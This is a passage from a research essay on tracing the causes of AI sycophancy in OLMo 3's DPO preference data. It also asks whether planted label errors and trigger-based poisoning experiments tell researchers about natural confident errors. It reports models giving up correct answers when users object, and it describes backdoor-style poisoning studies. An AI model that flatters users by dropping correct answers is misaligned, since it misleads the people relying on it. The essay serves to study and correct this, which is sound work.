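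The formula applies to conversations like those in the training data, which include almost no objections to correct answers. To become sycophantic in this way, OLMo 3 had to extrapolate from other prompts. The labels can all be sound, since Qwen3-32B's responses are usually better.

To test the idea, Blank and colleagues had other pairs of models write new responses to the same prompts and trained 15 more models on them with DPO. They compared each trained model's rate with $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates of the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses. This log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variance in the trained models' rates.

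Reversing every label in the delta-learning data lowered the rate from 38.1% to 0.6%. The 38.1% figure is from the paper's table, while its text gives 35%.

The researchers also replaced the responses in the DPO data for Tülu 3, an earlier AllenAI model, with new ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, while keeping the prompts. DPO on the original data had lowered the model's rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. After DPO on the new pairs, the rate was 27.0%.

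### Sycophancy or model size

The correlation depends heavily on Qwen3-0.6B, which has by far the lowest rate. It appears in six of the 16 source pairs that the paper lists, counting AllenAI's original. Recalculated from the published rates, R² is 0.77 for all 16 pairs but only 0.18 for the ten without Qwen3-0.6B. The slope is about the same in both cases, so these ten pairs do not contradict the relationship, but their log-ratios vary too little to provide much support for it.

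Model size predicts the result slightly better than sycophancy rate does, with R² rising to about 0.82 when the log-ratio uses the source models' parameter counts instead. Larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways, so OLMo 3 could have learned a difference other than sycophancy that also affects how it responds to objections.

The most informative cases are those where the larger model is the less sycophantic one. The table gives each source model's own rate in brackets.

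| Chosen responses from | Rejected responses from | Rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |

With the Qwen models, the rate was higher when the larger model wrote the chosen responses, even though that model was slightly less sycophantic. With the OLMo 2 models, the rate was higher when the more sycophantic model wrote them. The source models' sycophancy therefore cannot fully explain the differences in the rate.

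The label reversal is also hard to interpret because it changed more than sycophancy. The model trained on reversed labels learned to write like a much weaker model. Its accuracy on the full MMLU test was 39.3%, compared with 57.7% for the model trained on the original labels, partly because the test cut off its long answers. Qwen3-0.6B's low rate may not reflect good judgement, because it gave in 59.1% of the time when the objection named a wrong answer, more often than Qwen3-32B (54.0%).

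One possible explanation is that OLMo 3 learned to follow instructions more closely. Six of the 11 objections tell the model to correct itself, try again or acknowledge a mistake, and a model that obeys will change its answer. Blank and colleagues do not test this explanation. If it is right, the relevant signal would be in every pair whose chosen response follows instructions better, which is probably a large part of the data.

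### Imitation compared with contrast

The rejected responses contribute substantially to the effect. When Blank and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train OLMo 3 to imitate the chosen responses from the full dataset, the rate rose only to 21.3%, less than half the rise with DPO.

They then tried six other methods that use both good and bad responses: KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of APO. The rates ranged from 32.4% to 44.5%, all at least as high as with DPO. The highest figure is unreliable because almost half of that model's replies contained no readable answer. Still, the results suggest that training on a contrast between responses, rather than something specific to DPO, amplifies the difference between the source models.

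### A general preference for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe a more direct route. If labellers favour responses that endorse the user's view, a reward model can learn that agreement is good, and training against that reward then makes the language model more agreeable. They write $A(x,y)$, a number from 0 to 1, for how strongly response $y$ endorses the view expressed in prompt $x$, whether or not that view is correct. For a small amount of training against a reward $r$, the change in average agreement is approximately

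$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[A] \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}(A, r)$$

where $\beta$ is the constant from DPO and the covariance is over the responses that the model would give before training. Agreement increases if agreeing responses tend to receive higher rewards.

Blank and colleagues checked whether OLMo 3's labels favour agreement with the user. Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, scored both responses in all 259,786 pairs without being shown which one was chosen. In about one prompt in eight, the user expressed a view. The table shows the results by whether that view was correct. The last column covers pairs in which only one response agreed with the user.

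| User's view | Prompts | Agreement, chosen | Agreement, rejected | Agreeing response was the chosen one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 5,650 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 87.3% |
| Impossible to verify | 5,616 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 49.6% |
| False | 8,788 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 10.6% |

The labels reward agreement with true statements and penalise agreement with false ones. If OLMo 3 had learned from these pairs how to respond to a user's claims, it should have become less sycophantic. Across the whole dataset, chosen responses had an average agreement score 0.010 lower than rejected ones.

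This is good evidence that the labels don't openly favour agreement, but the judge scored users' views in general, not objections to a correct answer. Objections are extremely rare in the data. Only 4% of the pairs are multi-turn conversations, and a keyword search followed by an automated check found 11 in which the user corrected a fact. In those 11, both responses did what the user asked and differed only in quality.

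The formula from Shapira and colleagues can still describe what happened during training. DPO expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, and wrong answers became more probable after an objection, so the learned reward must favour wrong answers in that situation. The scores rule out one explanation, that the model learned this reward from labels that visibly prefer agreement.

### Two searches for the responsible pairs

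Blank and colleagues first tried the activation method that Xiao and Aranguri had used successfully on harmful compliance. Even removing the 60,000 pairs (23% of the data) most similar to a sycophancy vector had little effect on the sycophancy rate.

Their second method, logit-linear selection, starts with an instruction $s$ that produces the behaviour. It measures how much the instruction changes the log-probability of each response, and gives a pair the score

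$$w = \frac{\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)}{\ell_c + \ell_r}, \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x, s) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ are the lengths of the two responses. A high score means that the instruction favours the chosen response over the rejected one. The researchers screened 12 instructions and picked one that told the model to yield to social pressure. On 500 test questions, it raised the rate from 22.6% to 38.6%.

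They then trained one model on the 25,000 delta-learning pairs with the highest scores and another on 25,000 random pairs from the same pool. With AllenAI's training settings, the two models were equally sycophantic. With 12 combinations of more aggressive settings, the high-scoring pairs raised the sycophancy rate by less than 3 percentage points over the random pairs. Removing the top 25,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy.

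Unlike the activation method, logit-linear selection had a positive control for sycophancy. On Tulu 2.5, an older collection of preference data, training on the pairs it selected made a model more sycophantic than training on random pairs did. However, the method used only the first 20 tokens of each response, so it could have missed differences that appear later.

### Diffuse cause or missed cause

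Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is diffuse. As further evidence, they trained models on random samples of the delta-learning pairs and found that the rate rose steadily with the size of the sample:

| Pairs | Rate after DPO |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| 125,000 | 38.1% |

But a small set of pairs could produce the same pattern. If only 2,000 of the 125,000 pairs mattered, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 160 of them and a sample of 50,000 about 800, so the rate would still rise with the sample size. The results make it unlikely that only a handful of pairs are responsible, but they don't show whether a few thousand are or all 125,000.

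They do show that removing pairs is an insensitive test. If a method chose 60,000 delta-learning pairs to remove no better than at random, the remaining 65,000 would still produce a rate of about 30%, close to the original model's 31.6%. We would therefore expect a small effect from any method that ranks the pairs poorly.

A diffuse cause also does not by itself make filtering fail. Suppose each pair pushes the model slightly towards or away from sycophancy, the pushes add up, and their standard deviation is 100 times their average. Only about 50.4% of the pairs would push towards sycophancy, so the typical pair would look neutral. But over 125,000 pairs, the total push would be 3.5 times the variation expected by chance. Someone who knew the exact push of every pair could more than cancel this total by removing the 1% that push hardest towards sycophancy. If a filter fails, either all the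 pairs push about equally hard or the method does not measure the pushes accurately.

The activation method may have measured them poorly. Xiao and Aranguri found that their behaviour vector worked better when both activations came from the model before DPO than when one came from the model after DPO. According to their published formula, Blank and colleagues used the post-DPO model's activations for the responses it generated, so their vector could include other changes that DPO made to the activations. Their test also asks for a one-letter reply, which gives the vector little text to capture, while the training responses are mostly ordinary prose.

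Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, built a better vector using only the model from before DPO. They gave the model replies that expressed agreement or disagreement in words, such as an apology followed by a new answer. Adding or subtracting this vector moved the sycophancy rate between 0% and 90%. When they used it to remove 30,000 pairs, sycophancy fell slightly but significantly more than with the original vector, so at least part of the first failure was due to the method.

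Even the better vector did not pick out pairs that looked sycophantic. The training tokens that best matched it resembled those that best matched a random vector, and many concerned formatting or sentence boundaries. An LLM judge labelled fewer than 1% of the responses sycophantic, and more of these were rejected than chosen. These results are consistent with a diffuse cause, but also with a vector that captures sycophancy well in conversations about MMLU answers and poorly in other text.

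Another experiment by Fel and colleagues makes it less likely that the sycophancy vector was faulty. They kept all the delta-learning pairs but added a penalty to the DPO loss when the margin depended on the activations along the vector. The model's sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO, and the model kept almost all of DPO's gains on six other benchmarks. By contrast, when filtering the data reduced sycophancy, the model also learned less, much as it did with a lower learning rate. The vector thus captures something that matters during training, although it is of little use for ranking the pairs.

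The preference data is very unlikely to contain a small set of openly sycophantic examples, since two LLM judges, a keyword search and two attribution methods all failed to find one. It is still unknown whether a minority of neutral-looking pairs causes most of the sycophancy. The failed filters add little evidence on this point, because nobody has shown that they can detect such pairs.

Searching by source model worked much better. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone gave a rate of 21.1%, so leaving out the delta-learning pairs removed more than half of the increase from DPO. A developer who knew which model had written each response could have found this without scoring any pairs. Xiao and Aranguri also got their largest reduction in harmful compliance by removing whole source models.

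### A planted control

A first test needs only the existing data. The delta-learning pairs raise sycophancy much more than the GPT-judged pairs, so a method that measures what causes sycophancy should rank the delta-learning pairs higher on average. An AUROC near 0.5 for separating the two sets would suggest that the method had missed this difference. A high AUROC would be harder to interpret, because the method might only have detected the style of the Qwen models.

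A stronger test would plant the same behaviour in a small, known part of a dataset that does not otherwise cause it. Tülu 3's original preference data would be suitable, since DPO on that data lowered the rate of sycophancy. Experimenters could add 3,000 conversations in which the user objects to a correct answer, the chosen reply abandons the answer and the rejected reply keeps it. After confirming that the model had learned to give in, they would run the activation method and then a retraining check.

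If the method missed these pairs, its failure on OLMo 3 would not be evidence of a diffuse cause, because it would have missed a concentrated one too. If it found them, OLMo 3's data would be even less likely to contain a small set of similar examples. But the planted conversations would be openly sycophantic, so finding them would not show that the method can find pairs that look neutral.

That requires a second version, in which Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B write new responses to a recorded subset of Tülu 3's ordinary prompts. The subset could not be very small, because in OLMo 3, 10,000 such pairs raised the rate by less than 2 points, while 50,000 raised it by about 15. To check that the method was not just detecting Qwen3-32B's style, the experimenters could add another subset in which Qwen3-14B writes the rejected responses. In OLMo 3, a full set of those pairs raised the rate only to 15.8%.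 If the method ranked the first subset well above the second, and removing its top-ranked pairs lowered the rate, that would show it can detect this kind of cause. If it then still found nothing in OLMo 3's data, that would be much better evidence that no small group of pairs is responsible.

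## What planted errors can and cannot show about natural confident errors

The control proposed for OLMo 3 would test one method on one behaviour. Developers need to know more generally how far they can trust a method that finds planted errors when it is used on a confident error that nobody planted. The six cases so far differ a good deal in what they contribute to answering this question.

| Case | Corruption | Share of data | Concentrated cause | Target given to the method | Evidence that the model learned the error | Retraining check |
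|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips (Luo and colleagues) | Labels reversed by chance | 10–30% | No | None | Worse answers, but no confident error | None for the flagged pairs |
| Helpfulness data (Min and colleagues) | Labels reversed to favour long or sycophantic replies | 6.56% or 4.17% | Partly: one rule, scattered pairs | Validation pairs that oppose the bias | Weak | Partial, with no random control |
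| Science questions (Li and colleagues) | Wrong answers after a trigger | 10% | Yes | The planted answer | 80.9% of triggered prompts | Passed: fell to 5.3% |
| Reinforcement learning (Nautiyal) | Bonus for a nonsense word | About 9% | Yes, in the first 200 steps | The word itself | 40–100% of test prompts | Only for the known planted responses, in an earlier set-up |
| OLMo 2 (Xiao and Aranguri) | None planted; some labels favour harmful compliance | Unknown | Partly | 150 examples of the behaviour | Rose from almost 0% to 7.63% | Passed: fell to 2.86% |
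| OLMo 3 (Blank and colleagues) | None planted; no openly sycophantic pairs found | Unknown | Probably not | Examples of the behaviour | Rose from 12.5% to 31.6% | Failed: little change |

Only the experiment with science questions meets every condition, and it used single recorded answers instead of preference pairs. None of the other five studies reports a large margin in favour of the worse response. Most of them counted how often a model showed a behaviour, such as obeying a harmful request or giving up a correct answer, which can happen often without a strong preference. Nobody has yet planted an error in preference labels, confirmed that it made the model strongly prefer a worse response, traced it by attribution and removed it by retraining.

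### The argument from planted to natural errors

The case for trusting a method that has passed a planted test runs as follows:

1. The method finds errors that experimenters planted.
2. Natural errors resemble planted ones in the respects that decide whether the method finds them.
3. Developers can therefore trust what the method reports about natural errors.

Some methods find planted errors when they have a suitable target. They may not find natural confident errors as well, because planted errors could differ from natural ones in at least four ways.

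Natural errors may have less concentrated causes than planted ones. Experimenters have good reason to plant a concentrated error, as Nautiyal did, but natural errors are not selected for concentration. Blank and colleagues infer from their random samples that a developer could discard over 70% of OLMo 3's preference data without making the model less sycophantic.

Natural errors may also lack a surface marker. Experimenters choose which labels to change by a rule, which usually leaves a mark that a simple search could find, such as a trigger phrase or a longer winning reply. Xiao and Aranguri studied harmful compliance partly because no particular words identify it, but an LLM judge that rated toxicity still found many of the responsible pairs by their meaning, without attribution. No one has found a marker in wording or meaning for OLMo 3's sycophancy. Nautiyal remarks that attribution would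 be most worthwhile where the cause does not look like the behaviour, and planted tests cover that situation least.

Researchers also know more in advance about planted errors than about natural ones. Min and colleagues knew that they had planted length errors and chose validation pairs to match. A developer who finds a natural confident error knows the prompt and the two responses, which is enough to compute an attribution score but not to tell which feature of the responses misled the model.

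The last difference is how well the model fits the wrong labels. Randomly flipped labels usually contradict what the model has learned, whereas labels that teach it a confident error agree with what it has learned. Research suggests that many human labelling mistakes are of this second kind.

### Human mistakes and synthetic ones

*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) compares planted errors with natural ones in text classification. To get realistic mistakes with known correct answers, the researchers used cases where human annotators had disagreed. They changed 5% of the labels in a collection of tweets. When they picked the new labels at random, or by fixed probabilities for each class, the wrong labels had distinctly high losses. The losses on human mistakes were widely spread and overlapped more with those on correct labels.

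The researchers' explanation is that human mistakes depend on the text. An annotator who misreads sarcasm will misread it repeatedly, and a model can learn the pattern. Any method for finding suspicious labels will then tend to miss these mistakes.

*Clean or Annotate* (2021) offers weaker evidence that synthetic errors are a poor guide to natural ones. It compared eight methods for cleaning labels on a sentiment classification dataset. All eight performed about equally well on synthetic errors, with a standard deviation of 0.28 between methods. Their results varied somewhat more on natural errors, with a standard deviation of 0.34. The difference is small, but it suggests that a synthetic test may fail to show which method works best on real data.

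Some natural mistakes in preference data do contradict the model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) examined the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength, a measure of how clearly reward models favour the chosen response. Reversing the labels of these pairs and retraining improved accuracy on validation data. Such errors resemble random flips, and finding them helps clean a dataset. But the model has not learned to agree with these labels, so finding them does little to explain where a confident error comes from.

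Mistakes on close calls are also unlikely to produce a confident error by themselves. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) models the chance that a label is wrong as $\sigma(-t)$, where $t$ measures how clearly the pair's features point to the right answer. The error rate is 50% at $t = 0$, 27% at $t = 1$ and 5% at $t = 3$. It stays below 50% whenever the features point the right way at all, so these mistakes, like random flips, weaken a preference without reversing it.

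Mistakes may also depend more on the labeller's circumstances than on the text. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) questions the usual assumption that each response in a pair has a stable probability of being preferred, with disagreement as noise around it. It proposes that labels shift with the labeller's state. If so, wrong labels might cluster in certain working sessions even when their texts have nothing in common. Datasets often include timestamps, so a developer could average attribution scores by session or by labeller, though none of the six studies did this.

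For some pairs, it makes no sense to call either label wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. It distinguishes four kinds of answer: those given without an opinion, preferences made up on the spot, artefacts of the question, and genuine preferences. Excluding the least consistent annotators from two datasets of human feedback changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

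Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Preferences are least stable on contested matters, such as political neutrality or what counts as harm. Repeating a question can reveal answers that do not reflect a stable preference, but not an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean something other than what the developer intended.

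Flipping a label plants an error only if the original label was right. If the labeller had no preference, the flip replaces one arbitrary label with another, and the experimenters record an error that does not exist. A developer investigating a confident error should therefore first establish that the favoured response is worse. This is easy if the response contains a wrong sum, but it may be impossible to establish that one joke is worse than another.

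### Altered, wrong and responsible labels

Planted tests make it easy to confuse three facts about a label: that someone altered it, that it is wrong, and that it caused the behaviour. Examples from the six cases and from Koh and Liang's early work show how one can be true without another.

| Example | Altered | Wrong | Responsible for the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted science answers after a trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a group |
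| A planted flip that happens to correct a labeller's mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Mislabelled pairs that a survey found in Anthropic's data | No | Yes | Untested |
| OLMo 3's delta-learning pairs | No | Mostly not, as far as anyone knows | Yes, as a group |
| The four children left in Koh and Liang's hospital data | No | No | No; the removal of the other children was |

The experimenters' record shows only which labels they altered, so an AUROC based on it measures only how well a method identifies those labels. To find out whether a label is wrong, someone has to read the pair without knowing which response the label favours. Only retraining can show that a set of labels caused the behaviour.

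*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) separates two kinds of evidence in a study of models trained on synthetic data tables. The researchers knew which process had generated each table, so they could check whether attribution pointed to the expected process. They treat a match as supporting evidence and use retraining to test whether the tables a method picked affect the model's behaviour. A method can pass the retraining test without recovering the generating process perfectly.

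*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reports better accuracy after reversing a fifth of the labels. This shows that those labels, taken together, had harmed the model's average performance, but not how many of them were wrong or whether they caused any particular mistake.

### Where confident errors come from

Planted errors would be a reasonable model of natural confident errors if natural ones usually came from wrong labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on this. It studied five features that can mislead a reward model: length, list formatting, technical jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote responses to exaggerate each feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people then judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

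The preference models, which included four reward models and three language models acting as judges, disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. The people slightly disliked the exaggerated features. The average correlation between a feature and their choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model.

The −0.12 comes from new judgements of the rewritten pairs, not from the reward model's training labels, so it does not by itself show that the model learned from bad labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined the training data separately, using 2,500 examples and looking at pairs in which only one response had a given feature. The response with list formatting won 65.5% of the time, and the one with jargon won 54.4%.

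These imbalances are mild, and the labels behind them may be correct. A response with a list may have won because it was better organised or more complete. The reward model could then have learned to reward the list instead of the content. When the rewritten pairs separated list format from content, the model still scored the list higher.

The size of the imbalance is also a poor predictor of the size of the error. Lists had a larger imbalance in the training data than jargon, but the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the list pairs, because people liked lists too. For jargon, which had an imbalance of 54.4%, the models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. These are only two features, but a developer who looked for the most lopsided labels would have checked lists before jargon, where the error was larger.

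These results show which response the models prefer, but little about how confident they are. A reward model that learned only the 65.5% imbalance would add $\log(0.655/0.345)$, or 0.64, to the score of every response with a list. It would then prefer the list in every otherwise equal pair, but by a margin of only 0.64. The models' 89.5% preference for lists therefore does not show that they were confident.

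Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the models on new pairs in which the exaggerated response was the rejected one, and disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% without their having to find or correct any wrong labels. This fits the idea that the original data did not cover such cases, although the new pairs would also have counteracted any wrong labels.

Trying to remove an error can create the opposite one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. The oldest favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent this, penalised length so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The reward model that Min and colleagues retrained on reversed labels also shifted towards short replies in general.

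Fein and colleagues also measured how often the reward models preferred a wrong answer because the user had suggested it, using only questions that the model ranked correctly without a suggestion. The rates ranged from 24% to 63%. Three of the models came from the same training pipeline but started from different language models, and their rates were 24%, 31% and 43%. The models with rates of 24% and 31% both started from language models with 8 billion parameters. The starting model therefore seems to account for part of the error, and no ranking of preference pairs can reveal that part.

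The researchers then tried to remove the preference for agreement by deleting one direction from the models' activations. The method worked for length but not for sycophancy, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. Labels may have the same problem, because a correctly labeled pair that teaches a model to accept a user's correct suggestion can also make it more likely to accept a wrong one.

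They also found that reward models gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some of these language models. If a reward model learns to favour one model's style, every pair containing that model's responses may contribute a little to that preference, so its cause could be spread over a whole dataset.

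### Extrapolation from sound labels

A model can be confidently wrong even if every label in its training data is right. Suppose the linear reward model from the first section, which scores a response by its quality and length, is trained on pairs where the chosen response is always one unit better and one unit longer than the rejected one. The difference between the two is then always (1, 1), so the data cannot show whether quality or length matters. Training raises both weights equally from zero, and if it stops at a margin of 3, each weight will be 1.5.

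If the model then scores a pair in which the better response is one unit higher in quality and four units shorter, the better response's margin is 1.5 × 1 − 1.5 × 4 = −4.5, so the model gives the worse response a 99% chance of winning. All the training labels are correct, but the training data include no pair in which a good short response beats a bad long one.

Attribution gives a misleading result here. With the identity matrix as the Hessian, each training pair has an influence of +0.14 on the loss for the new pair, so attribution marks every training pair as harmful. In real data the pairs would also differ in topic and wording, so some would rank above others, and a developer might mistake the top few for labelling errors. Reversing their labels would teach the model to prefer worse answers.

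The same formula can help find the remedy. Consider a new training pair in which the better response is one unit higher in quality and one unit shorter. The model gives it a margin of 0, and its influence would be −2.47, a benefit about 18 times as large as the harm from one existing pair. A developer who suspects extrapolation could therefore score candidate pairs before paying for labels, then have those with the most helpful scores labeled.

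Very clear labels can make this kind of error more likely. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reports that a reward model trained only on the pairs with the strongest preferences quickly reached zero loss and learned surface patterns. Once a superficial feature is enough to predict every label, further training does little to teach the model anything else.

An error can also come from wrong labels and extrapolation together. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compared rewards learned from simulated users with and without labelling errors. The reward learned with errors was closer to the true reward on data like its training data, but further from it in the situations that arose later, during reinforcement learning. A test on data like the training data would have missed this damage, and might even have shown an improvement.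 In such a case, correcting the labels and collecting new pairs could both help.

### What an empty result means

An attribution method always ranks some pairs first, so a result counts as empty here if the developer removes or corrects the top-ranked pairs, retrains, and sees no more change than after doing the same with random pairs. That could happen because no small set of pairs is responsible, or because one is and the method missed it.

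How far an empty result should lower the developer's suspicion depends on three numbers. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the error has a concentrated cause. Let $s$ be the method's sensitivity, the chance that it finds such a cause if there is one, and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the chance that it reports one when there is none. After an empty result, the probability of a concentrated cause is

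$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for natural errors. If $p$ is 50%, $s$ is 80% and $f$ is 10%, an empty result lowers the probability from 50% to 18% (0.10/0.55). If the method finds 80% of planted causes but only 40% of natural ones, the probability falls only to 40% (0.30/0.75), so the search hardly changes the developer's view. Lowering the probability to 10% would require a sensitivity of 90%.

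The strength of evidence from a positive result depends much less on sensitivity. With the same false-alarm rate, a positive result raises the probability of a concentrated cause to 89% if sensitivity is 80%, and to 80% if sensitivity is 40%. If planted tests overstate a method's sensitivity, its negative results are therefore more misleading than its positive ones. This holds only if the false-alarm rate stays low, which is another reason to use random controls and repeated runs.

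Two empty results are stronger evidence than one only if the methods fail for different reasons. With a sensitivity of 40%, two independent failures would lower the probability from 50% to 31%, but it would stay close to 40% if both methods fail on pairs that look neutral. The two failed searches of OLMo 3's data may well share this weakness.

Even a reliable empty result does not identify the cause of an error. The cause could be spread across many preference pairs, in which case changing the source of the responses might help. The model could be extrapolating, in which case collecting new pairs might help. The error could also come from the starting model, which might call for a different one.

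### A stronger test

A better experiment would measure sensitivity and false alarms for several kinds of cause, including some that involve no wrong labels. Length is a convenient feature to test because experimenters can control it precisely. The target would be a pair of responses to a question with a settled answer, such as a mathematics problem, where the wrong response is much longer.

| Condition | Change to the training data | Correct verdict | Retraining check |
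|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Reverse 500 labels on one topic to favour long answers | A small set of wrong labels | Correct the pairs that the method names |
| Intermediate | Reverse 5,000 labels across many topics | A large set of wrong labels with a common feature | Correct the pairs that the method names |
| Diffuse | Lengthen the chosen response slightly in 50,000 pairs | A pattern in the data, with no small set responsible | Restore the original responses |
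| Withheld | Delete pairs in which a good short answer beat a bad long one | Missing coverage, with no planted wrong labels | Put the deleted pairs back |
| Unchanged | None | No planted cause | Compare the named pairs with random ones |

In the four conditions with a change, the experimenters would adjust the strength of the change until the model preferred the wrong answer by about 3 points. If the errors differed in strength, a method might seem to fail on diffuse causes only because those causes had produced a weaker error. A model trained on the original data should prefer the right answer, and both results should hold over several training runs. In the unchanged condition, the target would be a preference the model already has. A set of pairs that passes the retraining check in this condition may be a natural cause of that preference, so only a set that fails the check would count as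 a false alarm.

The analysts should not know which condition they are analyzing. One team would prepare the data, and another would receive the trained model, its training pairs and one confident error. The second team would have to choose its method, target and settings, and commit to a verdict, before seeing the record. This would prevent the kind of advantage that Min and colleagues gave two of their baselines by picking the best of 32 layers after seeing the results. It would also put the analysts in the position of a developer who sees a mistake but doesn't know that length caused it.

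The target pair needs care because a long wrong answer and a short correct one may also differ in style. Bharadwaj and colleagues addressed this by having a language model exaggerate the feature they were studying, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, since both would contain any traces that rewriting leaves.

Some of the wrong labels should come from people. If several annotators label each pair, experimenters could treat an expert's label as correct and replace it with the label of an annotator who disagreed, much as *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* did for classification. The mistakes would then follow human patterns, and the experimenters would still know exactly which labels they had changed. To avoid planting arbitrary labels, they could keep only pairs on which the expert gives the same answer when asked again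 some weeks later.

The experimenters could also vary the strength of the behaviour. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, the researchers kept the model and its training data fixed and made the test conditions gradually harder, for instance by removing more values from a table. The attribution scores shifted steadily towards training data with the matching problem. For length, the experimenters could use a series of target pairs in which the wrong answer gets progressively longer. If the same training pairs rank first whatever the length difference, the method has probably picked up something else about the target, such as its topic.

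One dataset per condition would not be enough to estimate sensitivity. Even if a method finds the cause in 16 of 20 datasets, its estimated sensitivity of 80% has a 95% interval of 56% to 94%. With the prior and false-alarm rate used above, an empty result would then leave a 6% to 33% probability that the method had missed a cause. Each dataset would need nine training runs: three with the original pairs, three without the pairs the method names, and three without random pairs. Twenty datasets would therefore require 180 runs per condition. That is feasible for a reward model like the one Min and colleagues trained on 15,000 pairs with a single graphics card. The larger conditions in the table would need more data, or smaller numbers in the same proportions. Few groups outside the large developers could afford that many full DPO runs on OLMo 2's 378,341 pairs.
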